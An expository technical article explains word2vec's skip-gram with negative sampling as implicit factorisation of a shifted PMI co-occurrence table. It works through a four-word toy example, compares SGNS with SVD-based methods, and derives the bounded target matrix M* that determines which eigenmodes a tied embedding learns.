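# Word2vec as implicit matrix factorisation: which eigenmodes a symmetric embedding learns and why

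## What skip-gram training sees and what has to be predicted

Word2vec learns a vector of a few hundred numbers, called a word embedding, for each word by training on which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Words with related meanings end up with vectors that point in similar directions. Some relations between words also become directions. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is closest to the vector for "queen". Text is the only input, so whatever the vectors encode must already be present in the statistics of neighbouring words. In principle, one could compute the vectors from those statistics without running the training.

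*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), written by a team at Google, introduced skip-gram, a model that takes one word and predicts the words around it. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced the slowest step of the training with a faster substitute called negative sampling. Most people now use "word2vec" to mean skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS).

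Earlier methods built word vectors from counts. Latent semantic analysis, introduced in 1990, tabulates how often terms occur in documents, then compresses the table with a singular value decomposition, which splits it into a ranked list of patterns, of which only the top few are kept. Mikolov's team presented their vectors as a departure from this tradition and cited earlier results in which neural vectors preserved relations like king–queen much better. But in 2014, Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* showed that SGNS itself factorises a table derived from counts, without ever constructing the table.

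### From running text to a table of pairs

In the sentence "fresh snow covered the ski run", a window of two words on each side of "covered" holds "fresh", "snow", "the" and "ski", which makes four pairs. The centre then moves along by one word, and the process repeats to the end of the corpus. *A KAN-based Non-linear Factorization for Embedding Layer Compression* (2026) uses 120 million words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of roughly 37,000 and a window of two, so each word occurrence gives at most four pairs. It also removes stop words such as "the" before the window starts moving, so the window around "covered" would reach as far as "run". Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, point out that word2vec's own thinning of frequent words widens the window in the same way, and suggest that this is one reason the thinning helps.

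Once the pairs are in the bag, word order and grammar are gone. All that survives is a count for each pair of words. Dividing by the total gives the joint probability $P_{ij}$, the chance that a pair drawn at random from the bag consists of words i and j. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, write it out as a sum over every position ν in the corpus C:

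$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\nu} [C_\nu = i] \sum_{\delta=1}^{L} f(\delta)\,\big([C_{\nu+\delta} = j] + [C_{\nu-\delta} = j]\big)$$

A square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, L is the largest window size, and Z normalises the total to one. The weight f(δ) = L + 1 − δ is larger for closer neighbours because the word2vec program picks a new window size between 1 and L at random for each centre word. A neighbour at distance δ is included only if the window size is at least δ, which is true for L + 1 − δ of the L possible sizes. With L = 16, an adjacent word counts sixteen times as much as a word sixteen places away. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the same window length on Wikipedia and does not count pairs that cross the boundary between two articles.

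Because the window looks both ways, $P_{ij} = P_{ji}$ and the table is symmetric. Summing a row gives the probability of a single word, $P_i = \sum_j P_{ij}$. If words fell into the text independently, the pair (i, j) would have probability $P_i P_j$, so the informative quantity is the co-occurrence ratio

$$r_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

A ratio of 3 means the two words appear together three times as often as they would by chance. The logarithm of r is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Church and Hanks introduced to language processing in 1990. PMI is positive for words that appear together more often than chance, zero for independent words, and negative for words that appear together less often than chance. It is minus infinity for pairs that never occur, and large vocabularies contain many such pairs.

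### Four invented words

A toy case keeps the arithmetic honest. Suppose a language has only the words "snow", "ski", "beach" and "surf", each with probability 1/4. The numbers are invented. Let r be 2 for a word with itself, 5/3 for snow–ski and beach–surf, 1/4 for snow–beach and ski–surf, and 1/12 for snow–surf and ski–beach. Every product $P_i P_j$ is 1/16, so each joint probability is r/16. Over a common denominator of 192, that gives:

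| | snow | ski | beach | surf | row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 24 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 48 |
| ski | 20 | 24 | 1 | 3 | 48 |
| beach | 3 | 1 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| surf | 1 | 3 | 20 | 24 | 48 |

Each row sums to 48/192 = 1/4, as required, and the whole table sums to one. One can read the entries as counts from a tiny corpus that yields 192 pairs. The PMI values, in natural logarithms, are 0.69 for a word with itself, 0.51 for snow–ski, −1.39 for snow–beach and −2.48 for snow–surf. The diagonal entries are larger than they would be in real text, where words rarely appear near themselves.

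### The loss, and what it does to two vectors

Skip-gram in its original form assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary as a possible neighbour, and normalising those probabilities means summing over 100,000 to 10 million terms at each step. Negative sampling asks a yes-or-no question instead: did this pair come from the text, or did the second word come from a random draw? For each true pair the program draws k random partners. It keeps two tables of vectors, W for words in the centre and W′ for words in the context, and takes $\sigma(w_i \cdot w'_j)$ as the probability that the pair is real, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Averaged over the whole corpus, the loss is

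$$\mathcal{L}(W,W') = \sum_{i,j}\Big[P_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-w_i\cdot w'_j}\big) + k\,P_iP_j\log\big(1+e^{\,w_i\cdot w'_j}\big)\Big]$$

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) gives the same expression with the opposite sign, as an objective to maximise. The loss depends on the corpus only through $P_{ij}$ and $P_i$, so two different texts with the same pair table have the same loss.

The first term falls as the inner product of a true pair grows, so it pulls the two vectors into line. The second falls as the inner product shrinks, so it pushes randomly drawn pairs apart. Differentiating shows how hard. Write x for $w_i \cdot w'_j$. A small downhill step moves $w_i$ along $w'_j$ by an amount proportional to

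$$P_{ij}\,\sigma(-x) - k\,P_iP_j\,\sigma(x)$$

At the start of training the vectors are tiny, so x is near zero, both σ factors are near 1/2, and the net pull between words i and j is about half of $P_{ij} - kP_iP_j$. With k = 1, the chance level in the row for "snow" is 12/192. In units of 1/384, the net pull toward "ski" is therefore 20 − 12 = 8, while the net push away from "beach" is 9 and from "surf" is 11. As x rises, the pull from $P_{ij}$ weakens and the push from $kP_iP_j$ strengthens. For any pair that co-occurs, the two balance at a finite x, which Levy and Goldberg found to be the PMI minus log k.

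Goldberg and Levy observe that without the second term, the objective has a trivial optimum in which every word has the same long vector. Once the common inner product reaches about 40, the model assigns every pair a probability of practically 1 of being real, and the vectors carry no information.

In practice, Mikolov and colleagues recommend k between 5 and 20 for small corpora and between 2 and 5 for large ones. They draw the random partners in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which in their tests clearly beat both plain frequencies and a uniform draw. They also discard some occurrences of frequent words, keeping each occurrence of a word with frequency f with probability $\sqrt{t/f}$, where t is around $10^{-5}$. A word that makes up 1% of the text therefore keeps only about 3% of its occurrences. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure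 in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) combines all these choices into two weights per pair, one on each term of the loss. The formula above is the plain case, with weight 1 on the first term and k on the second.

The SGNS loss has no bias term. SigLIP, a later method for matching images with text, adds a learned constant to its score, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that SGNS fixes that constant at zero. The inner products alone therefore have to account for the effect of k.

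### One table or two

A model with separate W and W′ is untied, or asymmetric. Setting W′ = W makes the model tied, or symmetric, so each word has a single vector that serves as both centre and context. The original word2vec is untied, and most users keep W and discard W′ after training.

Goldberg and Levy give a reason for having two tables. The word "dog" rarely appears near another "dog", so the model should score the pair (dog, dog) low. In a tied model that score is the inner product of a vector with itself, which cannot be negative. The objection is correct, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words it concerns only one of the 10,000 entries in each row. Karkada and colleagues (2025) use the tied version throughout and report that it does well enough on tests of word meaning. Tying also makes the mathematics much simpler, because the table of scores $WW^\top$ is then symmetric, like the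 co-occurrence table.

$WW^\top$ is called the Gram matrix and contains all the inner products between the word vectors. These determine every length and angle, and so the entire shape of the cloud of words. Rotating all the vectors together changes neither the Gram matrix nor the tied loss. A theory can therefore predict the shape, but not the individual coordinates of "snow", which depend on the random initialisation.

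### Which part of the table survives

The vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. Karkada and colleagues train with V = 10,000 words and d = 200 dimensions, so W has two million adjustable numbers, while a symmetric table of word pairs has about 50 million distinct entries. Mikolov's team used 300 dimensions for 692,000 words, and a full pair table for that vocabulary would have about 480 billion cells.

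We can state the shortage precisely using rank, the smallest number of patterns that add up to a given table. Each pattern assigns a score to every row and every column, and fills each cell with the product of its row's score and its column's score. Each entry of $WW^\top$ is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, which is a sum of d such products, so $WW^\top$ has rank at most d. The Frobenius norm of the difference between $WW^\top$ and a target table measures how far apart they are. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the ordinary distance between the two tables with every cell as a coordinate.

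An eigenmode of a symmetric table is a vector v with one entry per word, together with a number λ, such that multiplying the table by v gives λ times v. The entries describe a pattern over the vocabulary, and λ is its strength. In the four-word table of joint probabilities, one eigenmode has entries of +1 for "snow" and "ski" and −1 for "beach" and "surf". Multiplying the row for "snow" by this vector gives (24 + 20 − 3 − 1)/192 = 40/192, and the other rows give the same value with the matching sign, so this winter-against-summer pattern has strength 40/192. The other three eigenmodes are the pattern with +1 everywhere, with strength 48/192; the two places, "snow" and "beach", against the two sports, with strength 6/192; and "snow" and "surf" against "ski" and "beach", with strength 2/192.

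In this example, the same four patterns are eigenmodes of any table computed cell by cell from r, but their strengths depend on the table. The all-ones pattern is the strongest mode of the joint probability table. In the PMI table its strength is −2.67, while the winter-against-summer pattern has strength +5.08. The claim that training keeps the strongest modes is therefore of little use unless we know which table they belong to.

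Goldberg and Levy note that with one of the two tables frozen, the problem reduces to logistic regression, which is convex, so every downhill path leads to the lowest achievable loss. Training both tables at once removes that guarantee, and tying them does not restore it. The path training takes may therefore matter as well as where it ends. The usual idealisation of this path is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, which replaces the sequence of discrete updates with a smooth curve that calculus can describe.

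Goldberg and Levy ended their 2014 note by asking why the method produces good word representations, and answered, "Good question. We don't really know." Levy and Goldberg's factorisation result, from the same year, holds when the embedding dimension d is large enough for each inner product to be set independently of the others. In practice d is never that large, so the embedding has to discard most of the table, and the result doesn't specify which part it keeps.

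With only four words, we can guess which pattern the embedding will learn. If d = 1, each word gets a single number. Giving a to "snow" and "ski" and −a to "beach" and "surf" makes all sixteen products agree in sign with the PMI. If the numbers separated places from sports instead, the product for "snow" and "ski" would be negative, even though those two words appear together 5/3 times as often as expected by chance. With 10,000 words, there are 10,000 patterns and only 200 dimensions, so we can no longer guess and need to know the target table for training and the rule that determines which of its modes are learned.

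## Finding the matrix the loss aims at: shifted pointwise mutual information

Levy and Goldberg found the target table by supposing that training can set every inner product separately. For a pair with inner product x, the pull $P_{ij}\,\sigma(-x)$ and the push $kP_iP_j\,\sigma(x)$ cancel when

$$\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(-x)} = \frac{P_{ij}}{kP_iP_j}$$

The left side equals $e^x$ and the right side equals r/k. Taking logarithms gives x = log r − log k, which is the PMI minus log k. The loss for a pair is strictly convex in x, so this is its only minimum. The shift by log k appears because drawing k random partners for each true pair, rather than one, divides the odds that a given pair is real by k.

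For the four invented words, the targets are:

| Pair | r | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a word with itself | 2 | 0.69 | 0.00 | −0.92 |
| snow–ski | 5/3 | 0.51 | −0.18 | −1.10 |
| snow–beach | 1/4 | −1.39 | −2.08 | −3.00 |
| snow–surf | 1/12 | −2.48 | −3.18 | −4.09 |

"Snow" and "ski" appear together more often than chance, but at k = 2 the target for their inner product is negative. At k = 5 even the diagonal of the target matrix is negative, which a tied model can't match because a vector's inner product with itself is never negative. Word2vec's other settings, such as the subsampling of frequent words, only multiply the probabilities inside the logarithm by weights, as Karkada and colleagues show.

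### The premise about dimension

The derivation varies x for one pair while holding all the other inner products fixed. Word vectors can't be adjusted this way, since changing the vector for "snow" changes every entry in its row. The inner products can all match the table only if d is at least the table's rank. The example's PMI table has rank 4, so matching it takes four dimensions for four words, which gives no compression.

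Levy and Goldberg's own experiments used 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions. *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling* (2016) objects that the theorem "tells us nothing about the lower dimensional case", where the embedding has to compress and so might learn something.

Karkada and colleagues argue that gradient descent ends up far from the unrestricted minimum, the full PMI table, in finite time because the basin around it is extremely wide and shallow. The learned result is therefore not just the full PMI table reduced to the allowed rank.

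### The loss when d is small

Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, rewrote the loss in a form that holds at any d. Since $\log(1+e^{-x}) = \log(1+e^{x}) - x$, the two terms for each pair combine into

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{x_{ij}}\big) - p_{ij}\,x_{ij}\Big], \qquad G_{ij} = P_{ij} + kP_iP_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{G_{ij}} = \frac{r_{ij}}{r_{ij}+k}$$

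Of the training examples that contain the pair (i, j), a fraction $p_{ij}$ came from the text and the rest from random draws. The weight $G_{ij}$ is proportional to the number of these examples. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) fits a low-rank table to data by minimising squared error. Logistic PCA fits a low-rank table of log odds to proportions by maximum likelihood, and SGNS does this with the proportions $p_{ij}$. With no limit on rank, the best table contains the log odds of $p_{ij}$, which equal log(r/k). This special case is Levy and Goldberg's result.

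To see how much the rank limit matters in the example, take k = 1 and d = 1, with a for "snow" and "ski" and −a for "beach" and "surf", so that x is a² within a season and −a² across seasons. In units of 1/192, the row for "snow" holds 48 real examples and 48 random ones. The sign of x correctly classifies 68 of these 96, made up of 44 real pairs within a season and 24 random pairs across seasons. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(a²) = 68/96, or a² = 0.89. A least-squares fit of the same pattern to the PMI table instead averages the absolute values of the four entries and gives a² = 1.27. Its loss exceeds the unrestricted minimum by about one and a half times as much as the logistic fit's does. Because the example is so symmetric, the two fits differ only in the strength of the pattern. In a real vocabulary, the patterns themselves can also differ.

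The gap arises because the two losses weight errors differently. The SGNS loss for a cell exceeds its minimum by $G_{ij}$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p_{ij}$ and σ(x), which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (*PMI Matrix Approximations* also arrives at a Kullback–Leibler divergence as the criterion for small d.) For small errors in x, this excess is approximately the squared error times half of $G_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. In the row for "snow", the product $G_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ is 8 for the word with itself, 7.5 for "ski", 2.4 for "beach" and 0.92 for "surf". SGNS therefore gives a small error on snow–surf about a ninth of the weight it gives an equal error on snow–snow, while plain least squares weights both equally.

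Unequal weights also rule out the standard solution, which is to keep the table's d largest singular values and drop the rest. For a symmetric table, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenmodes' strengths. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this solution gives the closest rank-d table in plain squared error, but the theorem has no counterpart for arbitrary weights. Karkada and colleagues note that even the squared-error problem is NP-hard when the weights are unequal, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

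### What a singular value decomposition does to PMI

If we ignore the weights and decompose the PMI table by least squares, rare pairs can dominate the fit. This happens even in the example, where every pair occurs at least once. Snow–surf makes up only 1 of the 48 pairs in the row for "snow", but its entry of −2.48 supplies 70% of the row's sum of squares.

If a pair never occurs, its entry has no finite value to fit. Suppose the single snow–surf pair had been another snow–beach pair, with the same change in the other rows. The snow–surf entry would then be minus infinity. Adding 0.01 to every count would make it −7.1, and that entry alone would account for 96% of the row's sum of squares. Adding 0.0001 instead would make it −11.7, so the fit would depend mostly on an arbitrary constant.

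SGNS avoids this problem because the proportion $p_{ij}$ is zero for a pair that never occurs. The loss for that pair is $kP_iP_j\log(1+e^x)$, and the logarithm falls from 0.69 at x = 0 to 0.0067 at x = −5. Moving x from −5 to minus infinity therefore reduces the loss by less than 1% of the reduction from 0 to −5. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) also notes that reconstructing such a cell as −5 adds almost nothing to the loss.

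Large positive entries are also a problem. In a corpus of 1.5 billion words with a window of two, there are about 6 billion pairs. A word that occurs 100 times appears in about 400 of them. If two such words co-occur once by chance, r is 37,500 and the PMI is 10.5, while a well-supported association like snow–ski in the example has a PMI of 0.51. Levy and colleagues call this bias towards rare words the "Achilles' heel" of PMI, and suspect that SGNS avoids it because its loss is weighted and flattens at high values.

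### Repairs and what they lose

Adding a small count to every cell removes the infinities but leaves every cell filled. For the 189,533-word vocabulary that means about 36 billion numbers, and the choice of constant still matters. Salle and Villavicencio (2019) tried several constants in *Why So Down?* and found them consistently worse than clipping. Another old method is to write zero for the pairs that never occur and keep everything else. Levy and Goldberg point out that this ranks pairs in the wrong order, because two common words that occur together once get a negative entry, which is lower than the zero given to two equally common words that never occur together.

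Positive PMI, or PPMI, sets all negative entries to zero. Most cells are then empty, the order is consistent, and PPMI had a good record on word similarity well before word2vec. Levy and Goldberg defend it with the intuition that people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada" but would hardly come up with "desert" as a word that doesn't. However, PPMI no longer distinguishes words that occur together about as often as chance predicts from words that occur together less often. In the four-word example, clipping turns snow–beach and snow–surf into zeros, which splits the table into two unconnected blocks. The winter-against-summer pattern was by far the strongest in the unclipped table, but after clipping it has exactly the same strength as the all-ones pattern, 1.20, so the best one-dimensional fit is no longer unique.

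To imitate SGNS with k above 1, Levy and Goldberg introduced shifted positive PMI (SPPMI), which subtracts log k from the PMI and then sets negative values to zero. Only pairs with r above k stay positive, so SPPMI also discards weak positive associations. In the example, k = 2 makes every entry zero. SGNS subtracts the same log k but keeps the negative values.

Another fix, from Levy and colleagues, targets rare context words. It computes the denominator of PMI using the smoothed frequencies from which word2vec draws its negative samples. Smoothing raises the frequency of a rare context word, which lowers its PMI with every word it occurs with.

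### The comparisons of 2014 and 2015

Levy and Goldberg's experiments established how far a decomposed PMI table could substitute for word2vec. They used English Wikipedia (77.5 million sentences, 1.5 billion words), a window of two words on each side, and k values of 1, 5 and 15. They compared SGNS with the SPPMI table itself and with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) of that table.

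Levy and Goldberg first measured how far each method's loss was above the minimum. At k = 1 and d = 100, the SVD was 26.1% above it and SGNS 31.4%. Raising d to 1,000 reduced the gap to 7.4% for SGNS but only to 24.2% for the SVD. Raising k made the SVD far worse. At k = 15, its loss was about 265% above the minimum at every d, compared with 6 to 8% for SGNS. They suspected the cause was the growing number of zeros in the matrix, which can pull an unweighted fit towards an all-zero matrix.

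Levy and Goldberg also report that the full SPPMI table comes within 0.0001% of the minimum, which is hard to believe. A zero for a pair that never occurs adds log 2 to the loss for each random draw of that pair, whereas the ideal value would add nothing. In the four-word example at k = 1, clipping raises the loss by 15%. They estimated the loss from 10 million sampled pairs with one random draw each, but sampling noise probably can't explain a gap of that size.

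The second comparison used tests of word meaning at d = 1,000. In the similarity tests, the score is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and human ratings. In the analogy tests, it is the share of questions such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" that the model answers correctly. The table gives each method's score at its best k.

| | WordSim353 (similarity) | MEN (similarity) | Mixed analogies | Syntactic analogies |
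|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPMI table | 0.687 | 0.721 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| SVD of SPPMI | 0.691 | 0.735 | 56.7% | 44.8% |
| SGNS | 0.666 | 0.716 | 61.9% | 62.7% |

Although the SVD was poor at minimising the loss, it did slightly better than SGNS on similarity, but much worse on syntactic analogies. SGNS gives frequent pairs more weight, and Levy and Goldberg conjectured that this explains its lead on analogies, since grammatical relations depend on frequent words such as "the" and "had".

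A year later, Levy and colleagues asked how much of word2vec's reputation came from its settings. They built 672 sets of word representations from the same kind of Wikipedia corpus: 72 from PPMI, 432 from its SVD, 144 from SGNS and 24 from GloVe, a method that fits the logarithms of the counts. They ran eight tests, choosing the settings on one half of each test and scoring on the other. With a window of two, the methods were nearly equal on the six similarity tests, where the SVD averaged 0.633, SGNS 0.630 and PPMI 0.611. SGNS was clearly best on only one test, Microsoft's syntactic analogies, where it scored 64.4%, compared with 53.5% for PPMI and 46.8% for the SVD.

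Single settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Smoothing the context frequencies raised PPMI's score on the Microsoft analogies from 44.3% to 53.5%. Setting k above 1 helped SGNS on all eight tests, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and hurt the SVD on all eight, by 1.7 to 14.9 points. We would expect this if clipping after the shift causes the damage. Scaling each pattern by its full singular value, the textbook way to form word vectors from an SVD, averaged 0.551 on similarity, compared with 0.611 for scaling by the square root. An influential 2014 comparison by Baroni and colleagues found neural embeddings better than count-based methods, but it used the textbook scaling for the SVD and applied the shift and the smoothing only to word2vec.

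None of this shows that SGNS computes an SVD of PPMI, because different vectors can produce similar scores. Karkada and colleagues later found that vectors from PPMI differ from word2vec's in character as well as in performance. *Low-Rank Approximation of Matrices for PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2019) found that two other common low-rank methods did no better on PMI than truncated SVD. *Riemannian Optimization for Skip-Gram Negative Sampling* (2017) instead attributes the difference between SVD and SGNS to the change of loss and the ad hoc clipping, and treats SGNS as a direct search over low-rank matrices.

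### Weights and negative values, tested separately

Salle, Idiart and Villavicencio (2016), in *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations*, tested the effect of the weights. Their method, LexVec, fits the same smoothed PPMI table as the SVD and also uses squared error, but it visits pairs as SGNS does, so frequent pairs count for more. With 300 dimensions and the same window, one version raised accuracy on semantic analogies (capitals and countries, for example) from 49.8% to 80.5%, and on the Microsoft set from 31.3% to 45.7%. The weights are the most plausible cause of a gain this large, although LexVec also differs in using gradient descent, whereas the SVD is exact. SGNS still led on the Microsoft set with 50.5%, which Salle and colleagues attributed to clipping.

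Salle and Villavicencio then tested the negative values. In a sample of 100,000 pairs drawn the way LexVec draws them, 47% had positive PMI, 11% had moderately negative PMI, and 42% never occurred together. A model trained only on the cells that were zero or negative scored 3.6% on semantic analogies, yet it reached 89.6% at tagging parts of speech, against 92.5% for ordinary PPMI and 55.2% for random vectors. Negative PMI seems to capture a lot about a word's grammar but very little about its topic.

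The precise size of the negative values mattered much less. Clipping at −2 instead of 0 left accuracy on semantic analogies at 80.3% and raised it on syntactic ones from 62.2% to 65.1%. But training only on the positive cells lowered semantic accuracy to 56.1%. The fit therefore needs to include the pairs that lack a positive association, even if it records all of them as zero.

A bounded table can keep the negative values in order without letting them diverge to minus infinity. *Squashed Shifted PMI Matrix* (2020) applies the sigmoid to each entry, and σ(PMI − log k) equals r/(r + k), which is Landgraf and Bellay's proportion $p_{ij}$. At k = 1 the example's entries become 0.67, 0.63, 0.20 and 0.08, and a pair that never occurs gets 0. But an independent pair gets 1/2, so no entry is negative, and a minus sign no longer marks the pairs that occur together less often than chance. The strongest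 eigenmode of the squashed table is the all-ones pattern, with eigenvalue 1.57, ahead of winter against summer at 1.01.

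## Approximating the loss so that limited dimension can be handled

The squashed table has no negative entries only because it gives an independent pair 1/2 instead of 0. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry restores the negative values, and multiplying by 4 then gives 2(r − k)/(r + k). Karkada and colleagues call this table M* and derive it as the target of a simplified SGNS loss. Assylbekov and Jangeldin, who introduced the squashed table, had already removed the sigmoid from the SGNS objective, which turns training into a low-rank fit of that table. *From Hyperbolic Geometry Back to Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that the resulting vectors were comparable in quality to the originals, which is some evidence that a bounded table can work as a target.

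Starting from Levy and Goldberg's result means imposing the limit on dimension afterwards. Karkada and colleagues instead simplify the loss first, then solve the simplified problem exactly with the limit already in place. They admit that this may look like the coarser approximation, but it lets them calculate the path of gradient descent as well as its endpoint.

### Two terms of a series

The SGNS loss depends on each inner product x through log(1 + eˣ). Near x = 0,

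$$\log(1+e^{x}) = \log 2 + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{8} - \frac{x^4}{192} + \cdots$$

The series has no cubic term, so the error from stopping at x² grows only as the fourth power of x. The shortened series gives 1.318 instead of 1.313 at x = 1, and 2.19 instead of 2.13 at x = 2. At x = 5 it is far off, giving 6.3 instead of 5.0.

Put the shortened series into both terms of the loss, drop the constants and double everything to clear a fraction. Each pair then contributes

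$$P_{ij}\Big(\frac{x^2}{4} - x\Big) + kP_iP_j\Big(\frac{x^2}{4} + x\Big) = \frac{G_{ij}}{4}\,x^2 - (P_{ij} - kP_iP_j)\,x$$

where $G_{ij} = P_{ij} + kP_iP_j$, as in Landgraf and Bellay's form of the loss. Completing the square gives

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac14\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\big(x_{ij} - M^\star_{ij}\big)^2 - \frac14\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,{M^\star_{ij}}^2, \qquad M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - kP_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + kP_iP_j)} = \frac{2(r_{ij}-k)}{r_{ij}+k}$$

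The second sum doesn't depend on the vectors, so training on this loss is a weighted least-squares fit of the inner products to M*, for any d. The loss is quadratic in the inner products but quartic in the vectors' coordinates, because each inner product multiplies two vectors. Karkada and colleagues therefore call it a quartic approximation, and they call the tied model trained on it a quadratic word embedding model (QWEM).

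The numerator of M* is the excess of true pairs over random ones, which also sets the net pull between two vectors at the start of training. The denominator is the average of the true and random counts. In the four-word example with k = 1, "snow" and "ski" have 20 true pairs and 12 random ones, so the excess is 8, the average is 16 and the entry is 0.5. The table below gives the other entries, along with two extreme cases from the discussion of PMI.

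| Pair | r | PMI | M* (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a word with itself | 2 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| snow–ski | 5/3 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| snow–beach | 1/4 | −1.386 | −1.2 |
| snow–surf | 1/12 | −2.485 | −1.692 |
| two rare words that meet once by chance | 37,500 | 10.5 | 1.9999 |
| a pair that never occurs | 0 | −∞ | −2 |

Every entry of the target matrix lies between −2 and 2 because the series is truncated. For a pair that never occurs, the exact loss has no minimum, but its quadratic approximation has one at x = −2. This gives the pair a finite target, so there is no need to choose a small constant to add to the counts.

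### How far M* is from shifted PMI

Write y for the shifted PMI, so that r/k = eʸ. Dividing the top and bottom of M* by k gives

$$M^\star = 2\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+1} = 2\tanh\frac{y}{2} = y - \frac{y^3}{12} + \frac{y^5}{120} - \cdots$$

The hyperbolic tangent is close to its argument near zero and levels off at ±1 far from zero. M* is therefore the shifted PMI table with its extremes flattened, and the two differ only in terms of third order and higher. For k = 1, Karkada and colleagues derive the same relation in the opposite direction, by looking for a variable that cancels the second-order term in the logarithm.

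For "snow" and "ski", the gap between PMI and M* is 0.011. For "snow" and "surf" it is 0.79, so the approximation understates how far below chance these two words co-occur. Rare pairs therefore have less influence on a least-squares fit. The snow–surf entry accounts for 57% of the row's sum of squares in M*, compared with 70% in the PMI table. If the single snow–surf pair had been another snow–beach pair, the M* entry would be −2 and its share 70%. In the PMI table with 0.01 added to every count, the same entry's share was 96%.

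The expansion works best at k = 1. At k = 5, even an independent pair has a shifted PMI of −1.61 and an entry of −1.33 in M*, so the ordinary pairs that make up most of the table are well away from zero. Karkada and colleagues use k = 1 for their main comparison with word2vec.

### Making every cell count equally

M* would be easy to approximate at low rank if the weights $G_{ij}$ were all equal, but in the example they differ. In units of 1/192, the row for "snow" has weights of 36 for "snow" itself, 32 for "ski", 15 for "beach" and 13 for "surf".

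To even them out, Karkada and colleagues adjust their two weights per pair, written $\Psi^+_{ij}$ for true pairs and $\Psi^-_{ij}$ for random ones (1 and k in plain SGNS). In general,

$$G_{ij} = \Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij} + \Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j, \qquad M^\star_{ij} = \frac{\Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij} - \Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j}{\tfrac12 G_{ij}}$$

The constant-weight condition requires that both Ψ tables be symmetric and that $G_{ij}$ equal the same number g for every pair. The loss is then

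$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{g}{4}\,\big\lVert WW^\top - M^\star\big\rVert_F^2 - \frac{g}{4}\,\big\lVert M^\star\big\rVert_F^2$$

and the Eckart–Young theorem applies. The last line of the proof in the paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the second term. Setting W to zero shows that it must be a minus, because every inner product is then zero and so is the loss. The slip doesn't affect which vectors are best, but it would throw off anyone comparing a measured loss with the predicted one. In the example with g = 1, the lowest conceivable loss is −5.0.

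One choice that satisfies the condition is $\Psi^+_{ij} = \Psi^-_{ij} = 1/(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)$, which makes g equal to 1. For larger k, one can use $\Psi^+_{ij} = 1/(P_{ij} + kP_iP_j)$ and make Ψ⁻ k times as large. Infinitely many other choices work, since the condition fixes only the sum of two terms for each pair. But different splits give different targets, and M* could take almost any values between −2 and 2. The fixed ratio of Ψ⁻ to Ψ⁺ ties the target to r.

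This weighting reduces the influence of frequent words. Without it, a low-dimensional fit would use much of its capacity on words like "the" and "and", which carry little information about their neighbours. Mikolov and colleagues gave much the same reason for discarding some occurrences of frequent words. The drawback is that an entry based on a single chance co-occurrence of two rare words counts as much as one based on a million observations. That would be a serious problem in a PMI table, where such an entry can be very large, but here it can't exceed 2.

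### word2vec's settings as weights

The constant-weight condition isn't part of word2vec, so it needs justifying. Karkada and colleagues argue that word2vec's usual settings already move it towards this condition. They speculate that these settings act on text as whitening does on images, rescaling the data so that no direction dominates merely because it varies more.

Suppose 10,000 words follow Zipf's law, with each word's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The most common word is then 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest, and the products $P_iP_j$ span a factor of 100 million.

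Subsampling multiplies both Ψ⁺ and Ψ⁻ by the probabilities of keeping the two words. A common factor cancels in M*, so subsampling changes the weights and leaves the target alone. The word2vec program keeps an occurrence of word i with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{10^{-3}}{P_i} + \sqrt{\frac{10^{-3}}{P_i}}\right)$$

This is much milder than the formula in Mikolov and colleagues' paper. A word that makes up 1% of the text keeps 42% of its occurrences instead of 3%, and a word below about 0.26% keeps them all. In the Zipf vocabulary, only the 40 or so most common words lose any occurrences, but this still cuts the spread of the products to a factor of about a million.

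Drawing random partners in proportion to the 3/4 power of their frequency multiplies Ψ⁻ by a factor proportional to $P_j^{-1/4}$. Together with subsampling, this reduces the spread of the negative term to roughly 100,000, so the imitation is still very incomplete at the extremes. It looks better for typical pairs, because 90% of the words have ranks between 1,000 and 10,000, and their frequencies differ by at most a factor of ten.

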